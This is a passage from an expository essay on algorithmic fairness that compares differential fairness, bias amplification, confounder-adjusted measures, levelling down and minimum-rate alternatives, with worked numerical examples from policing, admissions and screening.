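| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers at less than half the level of suspicion they required for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers had a higher hit rate than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which would suggest discrimination against white drivers. But the model estimated that officers had a lower threshold for searching Black drivers (6% against 9%). Accounting for differences in risk can therefore expose discrimination as well as explain it away. The study covers only drivers the police had already stopped, so it can't establish whether the stops were fair.

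Islam and colleagues acknowledge that "infra-marginality" names this technical problem and that they also use the term for the philosophical view that requirement E opposes. The technical point, that a gap in rates doesn't prove someone used a double standard, is correct whether or not one accepts this view. Whether a gap that arises without a double standard is just remains a separate question.

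### The argument for equal rates, step by step

Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, identify two assumptions behind the philosophical view. The first is that people's risk or merit scores reflect what they deserve. The second is that the scores differ between groups for legitimate reasons. Foulds and Pan dispute both. Their argument, together with that of Islam and colleagues, has four steps:

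1. Potential does not differ substantially between protected groups.
2. Unfair conditions lower the measured merit of some groups, or raise their measured risk.
3. Institutions should correct for this, so that people's outcomes reflect the potential they would have realized under fair conditions.
4. Equal outcome rates are therefore typically desirable.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical and step 3 is moral. Step 4 follows only if the groups have no remaining legitimate differences, such as differences in what people choose to apply for.

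The claim that all groups have equal potential is hard to test because nobody can observe people's potential apart from the conditions they grew up in. Foulds and Pan say that there is little scientific evidence of legitimate biological differences in ability between racial or gender groups. Anyone who explains a gap by a difference in potential therefore has the burden of proof, though the lack of evidence doesn't prove that potential is equal.

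*Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning and discrimination, describes a modest form of the premise, in which individuals differ in ability and ambition but the differences cancel out across groups. Even then, rates may not be exactly equal, because the share of each group above the cut-off can differ. If two groups both average 100 on some scale, with standard deviations of 10 and 11, 2.3% of the first and 3.5% of the second score above 120. Words like "substantially" and "typically" are therefore necessary to the argument, especially for highly selective decisions.

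The evidence for unfair conditions is stronger. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) collects examples from education. One is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, a 2007 case at the European Court of Human Rights about Roma children placed in special schools on the basis of standardized tests. Roma children made up 50% to 90% of classes there, although Roma people were about 2% of the population. The paper also cites research that found teachers' gender bias affected girls' marks in mathematics and made them less likely to study the subject later.

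Such evidence shows that unfair conditions affect measured merit, but not how much of a particular gap they explain. Foulds and Pan concede that that share is often very difficult to assess, because systemic oppression works in subtle ways that nobody records. The case for removing a gap entirely therefore relies heavily on step 1. If groups have equal potential and no legitimate differences in choices, any gap that isn't due to chance must come from unfair conditions.

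Foulds and Pan borrow an image from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson. Two people are running a race, one in shackles, and the shackled runner has gone 10 yards when the other has gone 50. Removing the shackles then still leaves a gap of 40 yards. Someone could agree that this gap is unfair and still ask who should make it up.

*Relative notions of fairness* sets out three views of equal opportunity that differ on this question. On the *narrow* view, a decision-maker should treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now. On the *middle* view, the decision-maker should also discount differences caused by past injustice. On the *broad* view, society as a whole should let people of equal ability and ambition do equally well, for example by funding schools equally. An admissions office has to correct structural disparities only on the middle view. A supporter of the broad view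 could accept steps 1 and 2 but expect the government and taxpayers to correct the disparities.

The middle view also has uncomfortable implications in some settings. According to the chapter, taken to its logical conclusion, it could require a bank to approve a large loan to someone who can't repay it but could have in a fairer society. The case for requirement E is stronger where the institution can help people realize their potential. A university can do this by offering summer classes to students whose schools served them badly, but a bank can do little about a borrower's income.

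**What to do when the cause is unknown.** Foulds and Pan argue that an organization should usually correct a gap if it is at least as likely to be unjust as just. Wrongly removing a fair gap harms advantaged groups, while wrongly leaving an unfair one harms disadvantaged groups, who typically have fewer resources to bear it. If $p$ is the probability that the gap is unjust, and $H_A$ and $H_D$ are the harms to the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, correcting it does less expected harm when

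$$p\,H_D > (1-p)\,H_A.$$

If the harm to the disadvantaged group would be twice as great, this holds whenever $p$ is above one third. The argument can therefore support correction even when the gap is probably fair.

The argument is weakest where it moves from groups to individuals, because the person who loses a place through a mistaken correction may have few resources despite belonging to an advantaged group. It also assumes that a correction benefits the group it is meant to help, which isn't always true.

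### How a fairness measure can codify a disparity

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, St George's, a medical school in London, developed a program to screen applicants. Its developers adjusted it until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with those of the school's selection panel. The program was accurate in the sense that it predicted what the panel would have done but, as Foulds and Pan recount, it also reproduced the panel's bias by lowering the chance of an interview for women and racial minorities.

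A comparison of error rates can miss this kind of bias completely. Suppose an organization has approved 60% of one group and 30% of another, and a new system predicts those decisions perfectly. Measured against the organization's records, the false rejection rate is 0% for both groups. Yet the system approves people in the first group twice as often, which gives an $\epsilon$ of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

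Now suppose that 60 of every 100 people in each group were in fact qualified, and that past decision-makers turned away 30 of the 60 in the second group. The actual false rejection rates are 0% and 50%. An auditor who has only the records can't discover this, because the records list those 30 people as correct rejections.

Wachter and colleagues use this problem to classify fairness measures. A measure is *bias-preserving* if a system that predicts the recorded labels perfectly will always satisfy it, as with error-rate parity and calibration. A measure is *bias-transforming* if a perfect predictor may fail it, as with demographic parity. Error-rate parity amounts to demographic parity among people with the same recorded label, so anyone who relies on it treats the label as an acceptable reason for unequal outcomes. Wachter and colleagues object to making that choice without justifying it,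 but acknowledge that someone who sees no problem with existing inequality could reject their argument.

As an example of the problem, they cite the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to assign grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It relied on each school's past results, which capped the marks of strong students at schools with weak records. The cap disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. This removed the cap but left in place the unequal schooling that had produced the weak records.

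A defender of error-rate parity has several possible replies. One is that real systems are imperfect, and equal error rates then narrow the gap. If a system accepts a share $t$ of the people with a positive label and a share $f$ of those with a negative one, and does so equally in both groups, a group's acceptance rate is

$$f + (t-f)\,b,$$

where $b$ is the share of the group with a positive label. With $t$ at 0.8 and $f$ at 0.2, the groups with 60% and 30% positive labels have acceptance rates of 56% and 38%, so the gap falls from 30 points to 18. It disappears only if $t$ equals $f$, in which case the system ignores the label altogether. Calibration preserves more. If scores are calibrated within each group, their average equals the group's share of positive labels, so the average scores remain 60% and 30% however inaccurate the system is.

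The decision to correct a gap also depends on how reliable the label is. Whether a search found contraband is a fact, while a selection panel's verdict is an opinion. The COMPAS label falls between these because, as Islam and colleagues point out, it records new arrests, not crimes, and so includes any bias in policing. If a label is reliable, a perfect predictor's gap reflects a real difference between the groups, and objecting to it requires the structural argument, which is more than a complaint about bad data.

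Finally, wrongly denying someone an opportunity or their freedom is itself a harm. *Relative notions of fairness* connects error-rate parity with the middle view of equal opportunity because disproportionate errors can add to a group's existing disadvantage. Islam and colleagues also accept error-based measures where wrong predictions cause the harm, as in computer vision.

These replies show that bias-preserving measures have legitimate uses, but they don't justify a system trained on biased decisions. People who switch to a bias-transforming measure must still decide which differences should count. Wachter and colleagues themselves favor a version of demographic parity that compares people with similar values of a chosen attribute, such as salary, so someone must justify the choice of attribute.

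### Three versions of differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues offer three versions of their measure, which suit different beliefs about where disparities come from.

| Version | What it compares | What its user assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full differential fairness | Outcome rates across all intersectional groups | Differences between groups come mostly from unfair conditions |
| Bias amplification | The system's $\epsilon$ and the data's $\epsilon$ | The disparity in the data is legitimate, or someone else should correct it |
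| Differential fairness with confounders | Outcome rates within each level of a confounder, such as a department | The confounder is a legitimate reason for unequal rates |

They describe full differential fairness as relatively progressive and bias amplification as more conservative, because bias amplification relaxes requirement E.

### Bias amplification

If $\epsilon_1$ is the value for the outcomes recorded in the data and $\epsilon_2$ is the value for the system, the bias amplification is

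$$\epsilon_2-\epsilon_1.$$

A perfect predictor has zero bias amplification, so the measure is bias-preserving by Wachter and colleagues' definition. In terms of Johnson's race, the system is allowed to leave the shackled runner 40 yards behind but not to widen the gap.

Foulds and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied only when $\epsilon$ exceeded its value in the data. The table compares these networks with ones trained with no penalty or with a target of zero.

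| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy | Amplification, probabilities | Amplification, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: none | 0.839 | 0.266 | 0.210 |
| Adult: on amplification | 0.839 | 0.249 | 0.129 |
| Adult: on all of $\epsilon$ | 0.811 | −0.952 | −0.303 |
| COMPAS: none | 0.700 | 0.233 | 0.351 |
| COMPAS: on amplification | 0.692 | −0.130 | 0.338 |
| COMPAS: on all of $\epsilon$ | 0.686 | −0.360 | −0.339 |

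Ordinary training increased the disparity on both datasets. On COMPAS, the largest ratio between groups was 1.42 times as large in the network's decisions as in the data. The penalty on amplification reduced accuracy little or not at all, as Foulds and colleagues say, but it also did little to make the decisions more equal. The 1.42 figure for COMPAS fell only to 1.40, although the amplification appeared to be gone when measured from the probabilities. Only the penalty on all of $\epsilon$ made the decisions less unequal than the data.

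The measure also has a flaw that better training can't fix. It compares the largest disparity before and after, without checking which groups are involved. Take three groups with these approval rates:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60% | 60% | 20% | 1.099 |
| System | 20% | 60% | 60% | 1.099 |

Bias amplification is zero, even though the system has cut group 1's approval rate by two-thirds. It limits only the largest ratio across all the groups. Islam and colleagues say that it limits how much a system can increase the disparity between pairs of groups, but the example contradicts this if each pair is considered separately, because groups 1 and 2 had equal rates in the data and now differ by a factor of three.

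An auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the change for each pair of groups and each outcome $y$, then taking the largest:

$$\max_{y,i,j}\left[\ln\frac{P_{\text{system}}(y\mid s_i)}{P_{\text{system}}(y\mid s_j)}-\ln\frac{P_{\text{data}}(y\mid s_i)}{P_{\text{data}}(y\mid s_j)}\right].$$

For groups 3 and 1, the approval ratio rises from one third to three, so the result is $\ln 9 = 2.197$. This calculation would also flag a deliberate correction that helped a disadvantaged group catch up, so the auditor should also publish each group's rates before and after.

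### Confounders and the Berkeley admissions case

In the fall of 1973, graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley admitted a higher share of male applicants than of female applicants. But according to Foulds and Pan's account of the original study, more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The gap arose because women were more likely to apply to selective departments. Under full differential fairness, the gap would count as unfair even if every department treated its applicants equally.

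*Differential fairness with confounders* instead requires the $\epsilon$ condition to hold within each department, so the most unfair department determines the result. A limit on $\epsilon$ within every department does not guarantee the same limit for the university as a whole, as an example with two departments shows, although Foulds and colleagues claim that it does in Theorem VII.1 of their 2019 paper. An auditor therefore can't infer overall fairness from checking the departments alone.

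| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Easier department | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Harder department | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both departments | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Each department admits men and women at the same rate, so $\epsilon$ is 0 in both. Overall, men are 2.125 times as likely as women to get in, so $\epsilon$ is $\ln 2.125 = 0.754$. Berkeley's own figures should have raised doubts about the theorem, because the theorem would rule out a large overall gap in a university whose departments were all close to parity.

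The proof starts correctly by writing each group's overall rate as a sum over departments. It then divides each department's term, in both sums, by the women's admission rate in that department. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number doesn't change its value, but here the number differs between departments. In the example, this step turns

$$\frac{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2}=\frac{0.68}{0.32}$$

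into

$$\frac{0.8+0.2}{0.2+0.8}=1,$$

and the gap disappears.

Islam and colleagues keep the theorem, with the same faulty proof, as Theorem 1 of their 2023 article. They still conclude from it that protecting fairness in each department protects it in the university's overall admissions.

A weaker result does hold. Let $\epsilon_{\text{choice}}$ be the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' shares applying to the same department. Then

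$$\epsilon_{\text{overall}}\le\epsilon_{\text{within}}+\epsilon_{\text{choice}}.$$

For any department, the men's admission rate is at most $e^{\epsilon_{\text{within}}}$ times the women's, and the share of men who apply there is at most $e^{\epsilon_{\text{choice}}}$ times the share of women. Multiplying these two bounds and summing over the departments gives the limit. In the example, 80% of men and 20% of women apply to the easier department, so the limit is $0+\ln 4=1.386$, above the actual value of 0.754. The original theorem is correct in the special case where all groups apply to the departments in the same proportions, because $\epsilon_{\text{choice}}$ is then 0.

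Equal rates overall don't guarantee fairness within departments either. Suppose half of the men and two-thirds of the women apply to the easier department, which admits 80% of the men and 70% of the women. The harder department admits 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Overall, the university admits 50% of each, although both departments favor men by 10 points. Islam and colleagues informally suggest that $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on a system's unfairness when nobody knows how much structural oppression contributes. This example is also a problem for that suggestion, because $\epsilon$ is 0 but women have a reasonable complaint against both departments.

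### When a confounder reflects disadvantage

The confounder version treats the choice of department as a legitimate reason for unequal rates. In discussing the limits of their framework, Islam and colleagues note that gender discrimination varies widely by field and is a major factor in women's choice of college major. If women avoid a department because it treats them badly, comparing applicants within departments counts their avoidance as a free choice.

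Statisticians would usually call department a *mediator*, because a person's sex can influence the choice of department but not the reverse. A comparison within departments leaves out any effect sex has through that choice. Whether that effect should be left out depends on how the choice came about. Foulds and Pan describe a career counseling system from their own research that was trained on social media data and disproportionately recommended computer science and executive jobs to boys, and nursing and homemaking to girls. Later adjusting for field of work would hide the effect of such advice.

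In redlining, a clearer case, lenders who wanted to avoid minority borrowers refused loans in the neighborhoods where those borrowers lived. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that controlling for neighborhood would hide the racial discrimination, because the lenders used neighborhood to discriminate.

Leaving out a relevant variable can mislead too. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that researchers who adjust for differences between groups generally assume they have all the relevant information. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that an overall gap between women and men may reflect a task-relevant difference such as education, but a system with no overall gap may still rank women below men with identical qualifications. Ferrara proposes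 testing whether a protected attribute is still related to a ranking after accounting for the other recorded attributes. The test can't determine whether it is fair to adjust for education when access to education was unequal.

The three versions also leave out people who never applied. *Relative notions of fairness* observes that if a random half of one group's applicants had not applied, the group's rates would stay the same, and so would the results of the standard fairness tests. A department could therefore discourage women from applying and still pass a test of its admission rates.

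Before adjusting for a confounder, an auditor should find out why the groups differ on it and whether the institution contributed. Some of the evidence has to come from outside the admissions data, for instance from people who considered applying and decided against it. The auditor can also publish $\epsilon$ within departments, $\epsilon$ overall and $\epsilon_{\text{choice}}$ together. In the two-department example, these are 0, 0.754 and 1.386. Anyone who wanted to reduce the overall gap in that example should look at why men and women apply to different departments and how many places the university gives each department. Investigating the admissions committees would explain little, because $\epsilon$ within departments is 0.

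## Where a demand for equal outcome rates goes wrong

Equal outcome rates may be the wrong target even when an investigation finds that a gap is unjust and everyone agrees that the institution should correct it. The institution can equalize the rates by picking people at random from one group, by imposing a harm on more people, or by turning away people it would otherwise have accepted.

In 2016, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt wrote that any paper "adopting demographic parity as a general measure of fairness is fundamentally flawed". He objected that parity lets an organization choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. Parity also rules out even a perfect predictor if the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. Foulds and Pan wrote their 2020 defence of parity partly to answer Hardt, and they reply to each of the main objections.

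Their argument for parity starts from the view that equality is good in itself. They give the example of a parent with one toy and two similarly behaved children, and expect most people to find sharing fairer than giving the toy to the child who behaved slightly better. They add that parity can counteract prejudiced labels, avoid reinforcing stereotypes and make an organization more diverse, which may help it notice problems that members of the dominant group overlook.

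### Objections to parity and the replies

The most common complaint about requiring equal outcome rates is that it lowers accuracy. Take two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 qualified people in one and 30 in the other. A perfect predictor accepts those 90 people. To accept both groups at the same rate, anywhere from 30% to 60%, a system must make at least 30 mistakes, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 85% at best.

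Foulds and Pan reply that this loss is intentional where the records themselves are unfair, and that an organization that can't accept a large loss of accuracy can use a milder penalty. They look for the fairest system that keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy, and some of their fairer systems were slightly more accurate on new data. Their reply is convincing where the labels are biased, but weaker where the labels are correct and reflect unjust conditions, as with borrowers who can't repay.

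Another objection is that equal rates don't constrain who gets chosen within each group. Suppose each group has 50 qualified people among 100 applicants. An employer hires all 50 qualified applicants in one group and picks 50 applicants at random in the other, about half of them unqualified. Both hiring rates are 50%, so $\epsilon$ is 0, but the false rejection rate is 0% in the first group and about 50% in the second. The unqualified recruits may be tokens, hired to make the employer look diverse. A malicious employer could use their poor results to justify excluding the group later, which critics of parity have called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

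Foulds and Pan answer that people should not abuse the definition this way. They argue that no single measure can detect every kind of bad behavior, so analysts and representatives of the people affected should examine a system's decisions and add further constraints where necessary. Such reviews deal with deliberate abuse better than with accidents. A system with little training data on a group may choose among that group's members almost at random without anyone intending it, and intersectional groups often have the least data. Comparing false rejection rates can expose the problem, but only if the auditor has reliable records of who was qualified.

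Parity also promises little to any individual, since a group can have the right rate while a well-qualified member loses out. Foulds and Pan reply that each person at least starts with a similar chance, whatever their group. Differential fairness also gives people some privacy. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(s_i\mid y)}{P(s_j\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid s_i)}{P(y\mid s_j)}\times\frac{P(s_i)}{P(s_j)}.$$

Learning only a person's outcome $y$ can therefore change the odds that the person belongs to group $s_i$ rather than $s_j$ by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.223, even odds become at most 1.25 to 1. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the system judges anyone on their qualifications. Foulds and Pan accept that an organization should use a different definition where individual guarantees are essential.

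Finally, parity can spread a harm that nobody should suffer. Foulds and Pan discuss a satirical paper by Os Keyes and colleagues about an algorithm that selects older people to turn into food. It initially selects mostly white cisgender men, so its designers make it fairer by selecting more women, transgender people and nonbinary people. Foulds and Pan again reply that nobody should build such a system. They are right, but $\epsilon$ can't be the basis for that decision, because it only measures differences in how often outcomes occur, whatever those outcomes are.

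### The twelve guidelines

Foulds and Pan offer the following checklist for deciding whether and how to use parity:

1. Consider who suffers harm, what kind of harm it is and how it relates to past injustice. Involve the people affected in the design, particularly those whom the organization underrepresents.
2. Before using a fairness method, or deploying a sensitive system without one, try to find out whether disparities in the labels are largely unfair or legitimate. If the data can't settle this, look for studies of similar settings.
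3. If the disparity is legitimate, for example because of known differences in ability, don't use parity. Consider testing whether each group faces the same threshold of risk or merit.
4. If there are known confounders, use a measure that accounts for them, such as differential fairness with confounders, or use causal methods.
5. If strong guarantees to individuals are essential, use individual fairness. If only some other definition provides an essential property, use that one.
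6. If the harm comes from wrong predictions and not from missing out on a favorable outcome, use error-rate parity.
7. Consider parity if the disparities in the labels are probably unfair to a substantial degree, if disparities would reinforce harmful portrayals of a group, or if equality matters for the application regardless of the data.
8. If the cause is uncertain, but there is reasonable suspicion of unfairness and no evidence of confounding or legitimate differences in risk or merit, parity may be better than doing nothing. This assumes that accuracy falls only a little and no other method fits better.
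9. If accuracy is important, try different settings on held-out data and choose the fairest system that keeps, say, 95% of the original accuracy.
10. If no loss of accuracy is acceptable, consider penalizing only disparity beyond what is already in the data.
11. If there is strong evidence that most of the disparity is unfair, strict parity may be appropriate even at a substantial cost in accuracy.
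12. After deployment, keep monitoring the system and learning about the causes of unfairness. Adjust the method if, for example, outside researchers or activists find a flaw.

Foulds and Pan conclude that parity is not fundamentally flawed, but their view is closer to Hardt's than this suggests. Hardt criticized parity as a *general* measure and allowed that it might be reasonable in some applications. Guidelines 3 to 6 list situations in which Foulds and Pan wouldn't use it.

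The guidelines include no check for whether an organization achieved parity by making people worse off. Guideline 9 may even encourage such levelling down, because looking for the most accurate system with equal rates often causes it.

### Levelling down

If a system accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another, with 100 people in each, $\epsilon$ is 0.223. Accepting only 20% of each group would lower $\epsilon$ to 0, its best possible value, but would leave both groups worse off. 50 people would lose their acceptances, including 20 from the group that already had the lower rate.

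*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making better-off groups worse off without helping anyone. It has a long history outside computing. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which responded to a desegregation order by closing its public swimming pools, leaving both Black and white residents without them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971).

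Software usually levels down because doing so equalizes rates with the least loss of accuracy. As Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, parity alone doesn't determine what the common rate should be, so developers typically choose the most accurate system that satisfies it. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such decisions.

Suppose a system accepts 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The 20 weakest candidates it accepts in group A are ten people with a 60% chance of being qualified and ten with an 80% chance. The 20 strongest candidates it rejects in group B are ten people with a 40% chance and ten with a 20% chance.

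| Way of equalizing | Common rate | Expected extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 20 more people from B | 50% | 8 |
| Accept 10 more from B and reject 10 from A | 40% | 4 |
| Reject 20 people from A | 30% | 8 |

The most accurate option rejects ten people from group A. These rejections may make room for people from group B if the number of places is limited, but otherwise they help nobody.

Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of lung cancer screening. A system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients, so its developers make it flag more uncertain cases among Black patients. At some point, flagging more would produce too many false alarms, but a gap remains. The developers can close it only by making the system ignore warning signs in white patients. This leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and does not improve care for Black patients.

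Reducing an advantage can be justified. In President Johnson's image of a race with a shackled runner, moving the leader back 40 yards would help the other runner, because the aim of a race is to finish first. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue similarly that when goods are scarce, as with college athletics funding, men's programs may have to lose money before women's can get a fair share. They also discuss levelling down as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licenses while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. But a cancer diagnosis isn't a competitive good, and developers of fair software rarely identify a purpose of this kind.

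### A measure that includes absolute performance

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) object in *Fair Without Leveling Down* that differential fairness can rate a system as fairer even when it is worse for every group. One system correctly accepts 50% of the qualified people in its worst-served group and 60% in its best-served group. Another accepts 65% and 95%. The second system is better for both groups, but the first is rated as fairer because its acceptance rates are closer together.

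Their alternative, *$\alpha$-intersectional fairness*, combines an absolute term with a relative one. If $w$ is the system's performance for the worst-served group and $b$ its performance for the best-served group, the score is

$$\text{IF}_\alpha=\alpha(1-w)+(1-\alpha)\frac{1-b}{1-w},$$

where lower is better. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 only the worst-served group matters. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend 0.75 where mistakes cost some groups more than others, 0.25 where similar treatment is the main concern, and 0.5 by default.

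The relative term, however, takes its worst value, 1, when the groups do equally well, and it falls as the best-served group pulls ahead. If the system with rates of 65% and 95% improves until both rates are 95%, its score at an $\alpha$ of 0.5 worsens from 0.246 to 0.525, although one group has gained and neither has lost. Maheshwari and colleagues say that an $\alpha$ of 0 ranks systems as differential fairness does, but in their own example the formula gives the opposite ranking. Their published scores are close to what the formula produces, so the problem is not just a misprint.

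Replacing the relative term with $1-w/b$ would fix the problem, since this is 0 when the groups have equal rates and rises with $b/w$. The system with rates of 65% and 95% would then get the better score whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.5.

### How often fairness methods level down

Maheshwari and colleagues also report results for the best-served and worst-served groups, which makes their experiments useful despite the formula. They compared four fairness methods with ordinary training on face photographs, tweets and written responses about anxiety and numeracy. The clearest case of levelling down was with the FairGrad method on the photographs. The false positive rate rose from 8% to 14% for the best-served group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-served, but $\epsilon$ improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34.

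Maheshwari and colleagues say that a method levels down if either of these groups does worse than under ordinary training. By the averages in their tables, this happened in 19 of 32 comparisons, but the definition includes cases where the worst-served group gained. Both groups did worse in only 10 comparisons. In 8 of those, $\epsilon$ also got worse, so measuring differential fairness would have given some warning. $\epsilon$ improved despite a loss for both groups in only 2 of the 32 comparisons. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs.

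Their other finding, more worrying for intersectional fairness, is that the methods helped the worst-served group much less when more attributes defined the groups. With one attribute of the photographs, the best method improved that group's result by 0.26. With four, only one method improved it at all, by 0.03. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to each group having fewer training examples.

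In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data such as census and credit records and found what they call a zero-sum trade-off rather than levelling down. In 256 comparisons between two groups defined by a single attribute, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%.

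The disagreement is partly about what counts as levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran two popular fairness toolkits, but they count the advantaged group's loss as levelling down if the other group's gain didn't depend on it. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that much of the loss was unnecessary. When they applied the leading method only to disadvantaged groups, those groups still benefited, the advantaged groups kept their benefits, and the overall selection rate rose by only about one percentage point.

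*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) gives the most careful figures for intersectional groups, using four prediction tasks based on US census surveys. Among cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, 69.9% also widened the matching gap between intersectional groups or lowered accuracy for the worst-served intersectional group. Rerunning an ordinary model with a different random seed gave a figure of 55.0%. Almost all of the excess over that baseline came from one method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize error rates. This method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served group.

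Tomar attributes this loss to equalizing error rates. A system can always raise a group's acceptance rate by accepting more people, but it can't always predict more accurately for that group. To make error rates equal, it may therefore have to predict less accurately for everyone else. An auditor could have caught most of these cases by checking overall accuracy, since only 1.7% of the method's apparent improvements kept it within one point of the original model's. Among those, the rate of harm to intersectional groups was not clearly different from the 55.0% baseline.

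Results also vary with the task. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested fairness methods, singly and in combination, on a model that predicts strokes, and checked the results for intersectional groups. Some combinations improved both fairness and predictions, while others had no effect or made matters worse. Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The system improved the agreed measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement set no minimum for the total number of people reached.

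These studies don't support a single estimate of how common levelling down is, but they show that an organization that publishes only the gap between groups can easily miss it. This is another reason to publish each group's rate before and after a change.

### Groups in the middle

Even without levelling down, a worst-case ratio can miss a group's loss because it uses only the highest and lowest rates. If three groups have acceptance rates of 60%, 50% and 30%, $\epsilon$ is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If the middle group's rate falls to 30%, $\epsilon$ stays the same. The average gap between pairs of groups also stays at 20 percentage points.

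Foulds and Pan discuss a political version of this problem. If it is fair to help a runner who is 40 yards behind, runners who are 10 or 20 yards behind because of lesser injustices may ask why nobody is helping them. They point out that training with differential fairness improved results for almost every group in their experiments. This is reassuring about those systems, but the measure does not guarantee such improvements.

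### Other aims: the worst-off, enough for everyone, and priority

Political philosophy offers several alternatives to equality. *Minimax fairness* makes the worst-off group's result as good as possible. The name comes from minimizing the maximum loss. *Sufficiency* requires every group to have enough, even if some have more. *Prioritarianism* gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

The table applies each aim to invented acceptance rates for three equal-sized groups. A rate of 40% counts as sufficient. The priority score is the average of the square roots of the rates, so increasing a rate from 10% to 20% raises the score more than increasing one from 80% to 90%.

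| Rates | $\epsilon$ | Lowest rate | Groups below 40% | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 50%, 30% | 0.693 | 30% | 1 | 0.68 |
| 60%, 30%, 30% | 0.693 | 30% | 2 | 0.62 |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 20% | 3 | 0.45 |
| 80%, 50%, 40% | 1.099 | 40% | 0 | 0.74 |

The system with rates of 20% is the best by $\epsilon$ and the worst by every other standard. The system in the last row is the reverse. Its $\epsilon$ comes from its refusal rates, which are 60% for its worst-off group and 20% for its best-off group, a ratio of 3, and $\ln 3 = 1.099$. The ratio between its acceptance rates is only 2.

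These aims conflict less when the number of places is fixed. The system in the first row accepts 140 of every 300 people. If an employer must fill exactly 140 jobs, no system can give every group a rate above the average of 46.7%, so the worst-off group does best when all three groups have that rate. Minimax fairness then also requires equal rates. Levelling down to 20% would leave 80 jobs unfilled. The choice between equality and its alternatives therefore matters most for decisions without a fixed quota, such as medical screening, bail and many kinds of lending.

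Each alternative has a weakness. Minimax fairness counts only the worst-off group's rate, so it ranks rates of 31%, 31% and 31% above rates of 60%, 60% and 30%. It also depends on which groups are listed. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that results from a method that trains for the worst-off group varied greatly with the choice of groups on all four datasets it examined. Sufficiency requires someone to choose the threshold, and a simple pass mark treats a group at 39% the same as a group at 0%. Priority requires a formula for how much extra weight to give worse-off groups, and enough gains elsewhere can outweigh a severe loss to one group.

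The alternatives also differ on the five requirements:

| Aim | Every combination (A, B) | Each attribute alone (C) | Minority groups (D) | Structural disparities (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, measured by $\epsilon$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but levelling down also counts |
| Minimax fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Sufficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only up to the threshold |
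| Priority | Includes them all, but guarantees nothing to any one group | No guarantee | Depends on the weights | Only partly |

Minimax fairness and sufficiency meet requirement C, as differential fairness does, because a broader group's rate can't be below the lowest rate among its subgroups. Both apply the same standard to groups of any size. Priority may fail requirement D if its average weights groups by population, but unlike the others, it can give extra weight to groups that face discrimination.

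Requirement E is hardest for the alternatives to meet because they can all allow a large gap to remain. A supporter of E could combine a limit on $\epsilon$ with a minimum rate for every group. The limit would rule out rates of 80%, 50% and 40%, and the minimum would rule out a rate of 20% for everyone.

### Levelling up with minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, a form of sufficiency. An organization sets a minimum rate for every group, such as the share of cancers detected, rather than requiring equal rates. Lowering a better-off group's rate doesn't help meet the minimum, so the organization has no reason to do it unless that frees capacity for someone else.

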